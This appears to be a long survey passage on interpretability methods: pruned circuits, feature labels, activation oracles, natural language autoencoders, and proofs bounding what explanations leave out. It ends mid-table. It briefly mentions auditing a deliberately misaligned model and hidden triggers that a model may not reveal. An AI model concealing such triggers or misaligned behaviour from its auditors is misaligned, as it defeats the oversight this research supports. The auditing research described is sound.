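Most of these failures are evidence that the circuits are incomplete. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed both ways are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms, and their circuits also shared the fewest edges. Each circuit might fairly describe how the model handles the prompts used to find it, but describing it as "how the model finds the object in a box" would claim too much.

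As a remedy, Rai and colleagues first group prompts on which similar edges have high scores, then search for a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test. Grouping might also help to keep a rare branch that only a handful of prompts trigger, because those prompts could get their own circuit instead of having their scores diluted in an average.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

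A description can lose important details even if it keeps every component. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when researchers compress the values inside a component to make them easier to read. Their models were much smaller than current ones, but unlike in most tests on large models, the researchers controlled exactly which patterns appeared in training.

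Researchers trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models did this almost perfectly, even for new arrangements of brackets. On sequences with deeper nesting than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

An attention head selects which earlier token to use by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. To simplify the second layer's head, Friedman and colleagues collected these lists for 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions that accounted for most of their variation. With four directions, the simplified model gave almost exactly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its answers often differed from the original's, which were nearly all correct. A version with eight directions did badly at some depths just beyond the training range,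 where the original often succeeded.

The four main directions seem to record coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These are enough for familiar sequences, but the model uses finer distinctions on harder ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple demonstration with a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly but left the hard one at chance, and at least four were needed to raise the hard one above chance. The network computed both features, but the easy one accounted for more of the variation in its internal values.

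In both results, real parts of a computation went missing. Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that removed a cause of the network's mistakes. They made the attention head read only the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted mixture. The simplified model matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so anyone relying on it would expect the network to do better than it does.

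They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head that helps to copy names from earlier in a function, the model's predictions for repeated names agreed with the original's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% of the time on programming languages it hadn't seen. They found no clear gap on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. They simplified only one component at a time, and suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

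### What a readable number of features leaves out

The number of features a person can read severely limits newer circuits built from transcoder features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) measured how much behaviour survives under different limits on the number of features. It used public cross-layer transcoders for two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. On an average prompt, features were active 4,188 times in Llama and 5,190 times in Gemma, counting each feature once per position where it was active.

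Their method applies the idea behind EAP to features and keeps those with the largest estimated effects. A refined version takes another look at features just below the cutoff and promotes those that work better in combination with features already in the circuit. For Llama on the IOI task, the refined version gave these results:

| Active features kept per prompt | KL divergence | Faithfulness |
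|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Chen and colleagues think people struggle to understand circuits of 400 features or more. But 200 features recovered less than half of the logit difference, and 50 recovered less than a third. On Gemma, 200 features recovered 0.55 of it and 50 recovered 0.34. Circuits small enough to read can therefore leave most of the behaviour unexplained, and a rare branch would be only one of many things missing from them.

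The smaller circuits also looked easier to interpret. An AI system labelled each feature, and a second one wrote new examples from the label alone to test whether they activated the feature. On the documentation task, raising the limit from 50 features to 100 lowered the score on this test from 0.77 to 0.64 for Llama and from 0.77 to 0.62 for Gemma. The most influential features therefore seem to be the easiest to label, which means that clear labels are not evidence that a circuit is complete.

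One feature that disappeared when the circuits shrank from 100 features to 50 was active on the "and" between two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby". The shorter description therefore lacks at least one component that the model uses.

When Chen and colleagues removed features one at a time, only about 255 active features per prompt in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect. They attribute this to backups, other features that compensate for the loss. A search that relies on single removals cannot rank the rest, and its results hardly improved when it kept more features. On Llama, its KL divergence was 1.26 with 50 features and 1.13 with 800.

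The refined method had only a modest advantage over the simpler one, and only in small circuits. With 50 features, it lowered the average divergence on Llama from 1.33 to 1.22, but scores for individual prompts varied far more. The results also depend on the quality of the public transcoders, because any mechanism they fail to capture would be missing from circuits of every size.

### Circuits that the network never used

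So far the main fault found in pruned circuits has been incompleteness. The clearest evidence of false circuits comes from weight-sparse transformers. In 2026, a researcher repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable, but several of them misdescribed the models.

One test used a nonsense task. In the normal task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita" followed by an action, and has to continue with "she". The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model hadn't learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The nonsense task was harder to fit than the normal one, which needed about 10 nodes.

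The search can do this because there are so many possible combinations of nodes. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ sets of 30. Some of these sets will produce the required answers once everything else is switched off, whatever their nodes do in the full model.

Circuits for sensible tasks had similar problems. In the full model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. The pruned circuit contained the same head but none of the parts that direct its attention, so the head attended evenly to the whole text. The circuit still worked because the only values left for the head to move were strong on names and weak everywhere else. Someone reading the circuit would wrongly conclude that the head's attention in the full model doesn't depend on position or content.

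Some nodes also changed roles. One node in a pruned circuit distinguished questions from statements and helped choose the punctuation, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. A label describing the node's role in the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

The researcher then tested how circuits behave on new prompts, using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore get the right answer by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. When both people have the same gender, these two rules give different answers, and only the first rule is correct.

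The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the time on same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached a low enough loss. Many of these scored close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second rule.

The full model did slightly worse on same-gender prompts, so it might also use the second rule to a small extent, and pruning might have made this minor influence the whole explanation. Either way, the circuit wrongly predicts that the network will fail on prompts it handles well, and adding a rarely used branch to the circuit wouldn't fix this.

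One possible cause is the model's normalisation step. Pruning removes most of the contributions to the final layer, so normalisation magnifies the few that remain, and a component with a tiny effect in the full model can then determine the pruned model's answer. Keeping normalisation at the full model's scale made the circuits larger. It also made them generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

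The experiments also covered only three simple tasks. The researcher used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that replacing values with their averages might have been more faithful, although this would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The 100 runs shared one group of settings, so they are less independent than they appear. The researcher concluded that the pruning method was at fault and did not judge weight-sparse training itself.

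A commenter who had seen something similar when pruning graphs from parameter decomposition proposed switching off various selections of the components outside a circuit, either random or chosen to make the circuit fail, rather than all of them at once. The circuit would have to work each time. In the payment example, restoring the component that subtracts 10 would expose the memo circuit, which would then no longer block anything.

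The same test would also break the circuit through *h₁*, causing it to let some large payments through. To pass, the circuit would have to include both memo components, even though they cancel in practice, so the remedy would make descriptions longer. The commenter also warned that an unrestricted adversary can break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, and suggested requiring the adversary to use the same selection for a whole batch of inputs.

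### When many circuits fit perfectly

A stricter score would reject some of these circuits but might still leave several that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

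In one test, researchers ran every part of a network that could form a circuit as if it were a network of its own, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for the logical operations, such as AND or OR, that each neuron in these circuits could be performing. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each that were consistent with their neurons' values, or 45,543 in total.

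Researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, but this didn't show which algorithm the network used. They wrote down two ways to compute XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

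Some explanations are compatible because they differ only in their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled out such cases by comparing explanations with the same purpose and the same method of simplification. Two explanations are incompatible, in their definition, if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations the researchers found for XOR were incompatible with one another.

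As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

This is weaker evidence of invention than the nonsense task. A network can compute the same answer in two ways at once, so a second circuit may be a real backup, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a part that has no effect. But the network can't be using thousands of incompatible algorithms, so many of the explanations must be wrong, and the usual tests can't show which ones. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow them to one either.

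Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if people only want to predict or control a network. That is a good answer for XOR, because there are only four possible inputs and every perfect circuit gets them all right. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so two circuits that give the same outputs in every test could still differ on the one input that an auditor cares about. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that results from tiny networks may not carry over to language models.

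### Attribution graphs and new prompts

The researcher who tested the weight-sparse circuits expected attribution graphs to be more faithful, because the program that prunes the graphs ranks components by influence and doesn't search for a set that gives the right output. The researcher also wanted someone to look for graphs that make badly wrong predictions about unseen prompts.

*DifFRACT* includes a related test for an image-generating model. It removes one feature at a time from the original model, measures the change in another feature, and compares this with the influence the graph predicts. The agreement was similar to that in a slightly different test by Ameisen and colleagues on a language model. This is good evidence that many of the connections are real, since the changes occurred in the original model, not its replacement. But the graphs were still unpruned, and their 86 targets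 came from the paper's own case studies.

To test a pruned graph on new prompts, researchers would build the graph from one prompt, use it to predict how the answer changes when they edit that prompt, and then run the original model on the edited version. The payment network's graph for an ordinary payment would wrongly predict that adding both marks changes nothing, but the test would reveal the error only if someone tried that edit.

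## Putting the remaining components into words

A pruned circuit is a list of numbered parts, such as an edge from feature 4,127 to feature 9,310. People can't follow it until the parts have names, which researchers usually have a language model write. Most readers then rely more on the names than on the graph, but the names can be wrong even when the graph is right.

### Automatic labels

Most labelling programs follow a procedure from 2023, which Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Insights*:

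1. Run the network on a large dataset and record how strongly the feature responds to each input.
2. Collect the inputs with the strongest responses.
3. Give them to a larger language model, which writes a short label.

Researchers can then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other inputs. Precision is the share of inputs matching the label that activate the feature. Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that match the label.

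Suppose a larger payment network has a feature that is active on 10,000 of a million test payments. Of these, 9,900 are refunds, and the feature responds to them with a strength between 6 and 10. The other 100 are non-refunds with a certain word in the memo line, and the feature's strength on them is about 2. The 20 strongest examples are all refunds, so the language model writes "refunds". The data contains 10,000 refunds, so the label's precision is 9,900 / 10,000, or 99%, and its recall is also 99%, even though it covers none of the 100 non-refunds.

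Choosing examples at random wouldn't help much, because 20 random payments that activate the feature have only an 18% chance of including one with the word. A label based on the strongest examples can also miss the common use. If the word produced a strength of 20, the 20 strongest examples would all contain it, and the label would leave out refunds. But the mistake would show up in the score, because recall would be only 1%. A high score is good evidence that a label covers the common use, but almost no evidence about rare ones.

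Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to choose a wider range of examples. They divide a feature's responses into 20 bands by strength and draw 100 examples, favouring bands that contain few responses. If there were only two bands, one for refunds and one for the word, they would draw about a third of the examples from payments with the word. They then group the examples by which components caused the response, have a language model describe each group, and merge the descriptions into one label.

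This works less well if refunds and the word produce the same strength. The word would then appear in about one example in 100, and before the program forms the groups, it discards components that contributed to too few examples. This step is meant to remove noise, but it could also remove the only sign that the payment with the word was different.

Their other method, WeightLens, derives labels from the weights. It finds vocabulary words that match a feature's input direction unusually well, adds words from strongly connected features in earlier layers, and runs the model to check that each word activates the feature. The word doesn't have to appear in any dataset, which helps in finding rare branches. However, the method only suits features that respond to a word regardless of context. In the payment network, *h₂* has equal weights from both marks, so both would be candidates, but the check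 would reject them because neither activates *h₂* on its own.

To compare labels, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used four scores between 0 and 1. Clarity measures whether a language model can use the label to write examples that activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on the concept than on ordinary text, and purity whether it stays quiet on everything else. Faithfulness here has a narrower meaning than elsewhere: whether strengthening the feature pushes the model's output towards the concept. These are the scores for ordinary example-based labels from Neuronpedia, a public website, for features in Gemma 2 2B:

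| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

WeightLens labels had better clarity and responsiveness at all four layers but worse purity. Low purity means the feature also responds strongly to things the label doesn't mention. The faithfulness scores are even worse, with no method scoring above 0.05 at any layer. Backups may partly explain this, since changing one feature often has little effect. But a reader who sees "refunds" next to an edge to "block payment" will assume that the feature affects the output as its name suggests, and these scores give little support for that assumption.

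### Several features under one name

A circuit with 200 labelled features is still hard to read, so researchers often group related features and name each group. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand for their attribution graphs.

Giving a group of features one name can hide differences between them. Suppose a group called "refunds" has three features. Two of them each add 3 to the score on every refund, and the third subtracts 6 when the refund goes to an account opened that day. The description "refunds raise the score by 6" is right for nearly all refunds, but refunds to new accounts leave the score unchanged. Someone who tested the description by ablating all three features on ordinary refunds would confirm it and miss this exception.

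Grouping also makes a graph look shorter without simplifying the computation, much like Filan's "apply *f₁*, then apply *f₂*". An easy precaution is to report the range of the group's effects (here 0 to 6) next to its name, though the range is only as reliable as the inputs used to measure it.

### Describing activations in free text

Some newer systems skip the dictionary of features and describe an activation directly, meaning the whole list of values a model holds at one layer and one position in a text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, a model had to hint at a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the oracle identified the word from the model's activations. More varied training data consistently improved the oracles.

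A copy of a model may be the best tool for explaining it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to describe its own features better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama could describe them.

An explainer's correct answers don't show that it has found anything beyond the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks the explainer could get everything in the descriptions directly from the model's input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text.

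Training an oracle also requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using two language models. A verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a description of under 500 tokens, and a reconstructor produces an estimate *ĥ* from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

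Nothing in this objective makes the description readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start both models on summaries of text snippets written by Claude. They measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. Accuracy on tests with known answers also rose, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, it went from 83% to 86%.

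### Invented claims

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 system's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that claims repeated at neighbouring positions were more often true, so they recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

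The themes seem to reflect something in the model. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme. In another test, an automated auditor used the descriptions to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly, without seeing its training data. Descriptions from a layer just before the model's midpoint named the cause, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the resulting behaviours.

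In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A passport number, for example, identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar system. His system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at recognising what the activations contained.

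An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection. The researchers trained two systems for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from sensible summaries and the other from deliberately implausible ones. The systems explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a Claude model judged 7.6% of the first system's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

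One likely reason is that both systems tended to get the last word of the text right. A system trained to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67. Training did remove pure padding, though. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared in fewer than 100 training steps. These were small models with little training data, so the percentages probably don't apply to larger systems. Still, the reconstruction score can't replace checking the claims.

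Other researchers have started to check claims separately. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores descriptions for usefulness, invented content and writing quality. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the researchers know the true content of each activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for knowledge that a model may not state when asked, such as an essay writer's native language.

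### Why one activation is not the network

Even a description with no false claims would cover only one activation. For an ordinary $8,000 payment, a perfect description of the payment network's internal values would be "$3,000 over the threshold, not carrying both marks". It would leave out the weights, so a reader couldn't work out what the network does with other payments.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method can't currently show what algorithm a model implements. They also warn that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so they consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

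### Concepts without human names

Labels and free-text descriptions both assume that human language has words for what the network computes, or that people could learn the concepts and invent the words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if they affect a model's behaviour but no human could ever understand them. Under the strong form of their principle of explanatory optimism, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Under the weak form, they can understand most of it.

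The weak form is more believable but less useful for a safety check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could refer to the share of variance explained. A network could then satisfy the principle and still have a rare branch that nobody understands. They offer no argument that either form is true, and they don't define the class of intelligences.

Many features have clear names, but these may be the easiest ones to find, so they don't show that the rest can be named. A feature without a good label could represent a concept unfamiliar to humans, but it could also be a mixture of familiar concepts that the dictionary didn't separate, or something the labelling model missed.

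### Compression as a test of optimism

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) connect the conjecture to description length in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They want explanations with parts that people can understand separately and combine to recover the behaviour of the whole. Each part's description must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. This rules out labels such as "a mathematical function", which are true but useless. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the smallest

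*L* = *L*_rep + *L*_int,

where *L*_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their wiring, and *L*_int is the number needed to relate the components to human concepts. Redrawing the network with simpler parts gives a better explanation only if the saving in *L*_rep is at least as large as any increase in *L*_int. For example, suppose that splitting a 1,000-bit component gives three parts of 200 bits each and 100 bits of extra wiring, which saves 300 bits. If explaining the parts takes 150 more bits than explaining the original, the split is worthwhile. If it takes 450 more, the new graph is shorter but harder to understand.

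The choice of code for *L*_rep is optimistic. Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks networks by how hard they are for people to understand, every compression is guaranteed to give a simpler explanation overall. This result is valid, but the problem is now to find such a code, and nobody has shown that sparsity or any other measure ranks networks this way.

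Their results don't depend on the optimistic view being true. They argue that if the parts of a network have no simpler interpretation, attempts to compress it under such a code will fail and thereby reveal this. That would make the conjecture testable, at least for one network at a time. But an attempt could also fail because the search was poor or the code was wrong, so only many failures with different methods would be strong evidence of alien concepts.

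A successful compression can also mislead, because Gauderis and colleagues let researchers measure error on only the data they care about, and that data may contain no rare cases.

### Choosing between explanations

When two descriptions fit the same network, simplicity is only one reason to prefer one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for a longer list of explanatory virtues, properties that they consider signs of truth. Apart from simplicity and internal consistency, the main ones are:

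| Virtue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the data used to build the explanation | "Refunds" predicts the feature's activity on the test payments |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts data that wasn't available then | The label still works on next year's payments |
| Precision | Rules out many possible observations | "Refunds" rules out more than "various payments" |
| Co-explanation | Accounts for observations together, beyond explaining each separately | One feature explains why the network blocks some payments and delays others |
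| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that a test could contradict | A refund that doesn't activate the feature counts against the label |
| Hard to vary | No small edit gives a better balance of accuracy and complexity | Adding an exception to the label makes it worse |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | A law about networks predicts that such a feature will form |

They give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. By these standards, sparse autoencoders make testable claims but are too easy to adjust, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason. Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability, but researchers usually study them one at a time and rarely look for parts shared between tasks or for general laws.

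Rare behaviour is a problem for this list as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit increases log(accuracy) − complexity, and here both terms are measured in bits. Under the label "refunds", 100 of the 990,000 payments that aren't refunds still activate the feature, so the best forecast gives each of these payments a 1 in 9,900 chance of activating it. Each exception then lowers log(accuracy) by log₂ 9,900, or about 13 bits, and all the payments that aren't refunds lower it by about 1,470 bits in total. A 25-character clause about the word in the memo line would remove this loss and add only 200 bits of complexity, so the longer label is better.

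With only one such payment in the million, the clause would save about 21 bits but take 200 bits to state, so "refunds" would score better. The clause saves more bits than it adds only if at least 12 payments in the million contain the word. As with pruning, rarer cases would need a severity weight to stay in the description.

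## Proofs and worst-case bounds on what was left out

Unlike a severity weight, a proof can also cover cases that nobody has found yet. The prover assumes that the parts missing from a description cause as much error as possible, then works out where the description must still be right.

The description "blocks payments over $5,000" leaves out *h₂*. At its highest, *h₂* lowers the score by more than *h₁* can raise it for any payment within the bank's limit. A proof that allows for this can't show that the network blocks any large payment, so it covers only payments of $5,000 or less. If those make up half of all payments, the proven agreement is 50%. Adding the line "*h₂* is zero unless a payment has both marks" raises it to at least 99.9999%. A reader can therefore tell from the low figure that the description leaves out something important, even if nobody has ever seen it act.

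### Proving how accurate a small model is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this pessimal ablation. They tried it on one-layer transformers, with a single attention head and no MLP, that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

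In each model, the head attends mostly to the largest number, because raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers and the route that bypasses the head have very little effect.

To turn this account into a guarantee, the researchers wrote programs that read a model's weights and return a number, then proved that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The proof for one model consists of this general argument and a record of running the program on that model's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

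They wrote 102 of these programs. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. The others use the two-step account to avoid most of that work. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
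| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified further | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic one takes about 2 million but guarantees only 70% accuracy. The names describe how the number of operations grows with the number of possible tokens, so all three sub-cubic proofs would save more operations relative to the cubic one on models with larger vocabularies.

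The last column measures the unexplained remainder. It counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions are correct. For brute force, this is one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion.

### How the shorter proofs save work

The cubic proof works because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 40, 12, 7, 23. The model's output depends on the largest number (40), the last one (23, which the head uses to compute where to attend) and a mixture of the other two. If the model is right on inputs such as 40, 12, 12, 23 and 40, 7, 7, 23, it must also be right on the original input. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Order hardly affects these models' outputs, so the program assumes the worst order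 instead of trying each one.

The sub-cubic proofs also don't check each value of the third number separately. If it is well below the largest, the program assumes that it is whichever small number would do the most harm. If the model's answer is correct in that case, it is correct for all the small numbers, but otherwise the program counts them all as errors, including those the model handles well.

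Some of the accuracy lost this way comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number *y*. When *y* is 0 the parts are 0 and 10, and when *y* is 1 they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0, because those values occur at different values of *y*. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the predictable share of one part into the other before finding the lowest values. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 35%.

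Some proofs also assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, which is nearly true of all the models but closer to true for some than for others. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same type, models that fit this assumption more closely tended to get higher bounds. A proven bound can therefore serve as a measure of an explanation's faithfulness that doesn't require choosing an ablation value, which avoids much of the dispute over whether to use zeros or means.

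### Small numbers and growing errors

Pessimal ablation takes the worst case over the unexplained parts, but the guarantee is still an average over inputs. A proven accuracy of 95.31% allows the model to be wrong on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it would not rule out a hidden branch that affected only a few hundred. However, the cubic proof proves the model correct on specific inputs, so it should be possible to list the remaining inputs and run the model on them, using about a twentieth of the compute that brute force needs.

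"It copies the number it attends to" describes the models well for numbers above about 6, but for smaller ones the head often promotes some other number more strongly. The summary is therefore poor when all four numbers are 6 or less, which happens on 2,401 inputs, or about 0.01% of the total. A test on 1,000 random inputs would have a 13% chance of including one. Even if a proof counted the model as wrong on all 2,401, the guarantee would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points.

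A more serious obstacle for larger models is that worst-case errors build up. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying the product of these matrices introduced a small error. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

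Worst-case bounds get looser as networks get deeper. If each of ten layers could double the error from the layer before, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10. In practice most errors might cancel, but a proof must show why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

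The researchers had other reservations too. The task is a toy one, the models have no MLPs, and the researchers learned nothing new about the models from the proofs. They also couldn't find a low-compute way to check the copying step without multiplying out the matrices.

### A proof that covers an MLP

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an MLP. The models it studies add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 make 11. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the method. The model places each number on a circle and averages the two points, which gives a point halfway between them. The MLP then doubles the angle of that point to get the angle of the sum. But the earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every pair of numbers, which doesn't explain how the MLP does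 it.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle *φ* and has its greatest effect on the output at twice that angle. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)) × cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

taken over the whole circle. Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer, and *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve.

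This makes the MLP much easier to check, because the exact value of the integral is known and only the gap between the rectangles and the curve needs a bound. If the slope of the curve is never more than 2, a rectangle 0.05 wide whose height matches the curve at its midpoint is off by at most 0.00125. A program can add up these bounds in one pass through the neurons, without running the MLP on any of the 3,481 pairs. Its running time is proportional to the number of weights, while that of brute force is proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs.

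Yip and colleagues set a modest standard for success, regarding any limit below 100% of the quantity's size as evidence that the interpretation has some validity. They also checked the pattern in 150 other models.

They also explained why the main method fails when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle. The average of such a pair is at the centre and has no angle to double. The models handle these pairs with a second set of circles, on which the numbers are spaced twice as far apart. A description that left out the second set as a minor detail would predict mistakes that the models don't make.

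### Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

These proofs need a hand-made argument for each kind of model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses general-purpose verification software instead. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output. It tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output, or to find one that does.

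The definition of an input-robust circuit depends on a set of reference inputs, a distance ε, a tolerance δ and fixed values for everything outside the circuit. With those values in place, a circuit is input-robust if its output differs from the network's by at most δ on every input within ε of a reference input. Sampling cannot establish that a circuit is input-robust, because there are infinitely many such inputs.

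Verifiers normally examine one network, so the researchers combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input. An output is forbidden if the two halves' results differ by more than δ.

A second test covers the choice of ablation values. It keeps the reference input fixed and lets the omitted components take any values they could have on another region of inputs. The two halves now receive separate inputs, and the full network supplies the values for the components missing from the circuit. A circuit that passes is patching-robust, meaning that its output stays within the tolerance whichever of these values the omitted components take. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial training also looks for harmful ablations, but it can't prove that no worse one exists.

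Hadad and colleagues built circuits by removing one component at a time. One version checked each removal on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof of input robustness. They ran both versions on 100 batches of images from each of four datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet).

| Dataset | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Robust circuits, sampled | Robust circuits, certified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
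|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
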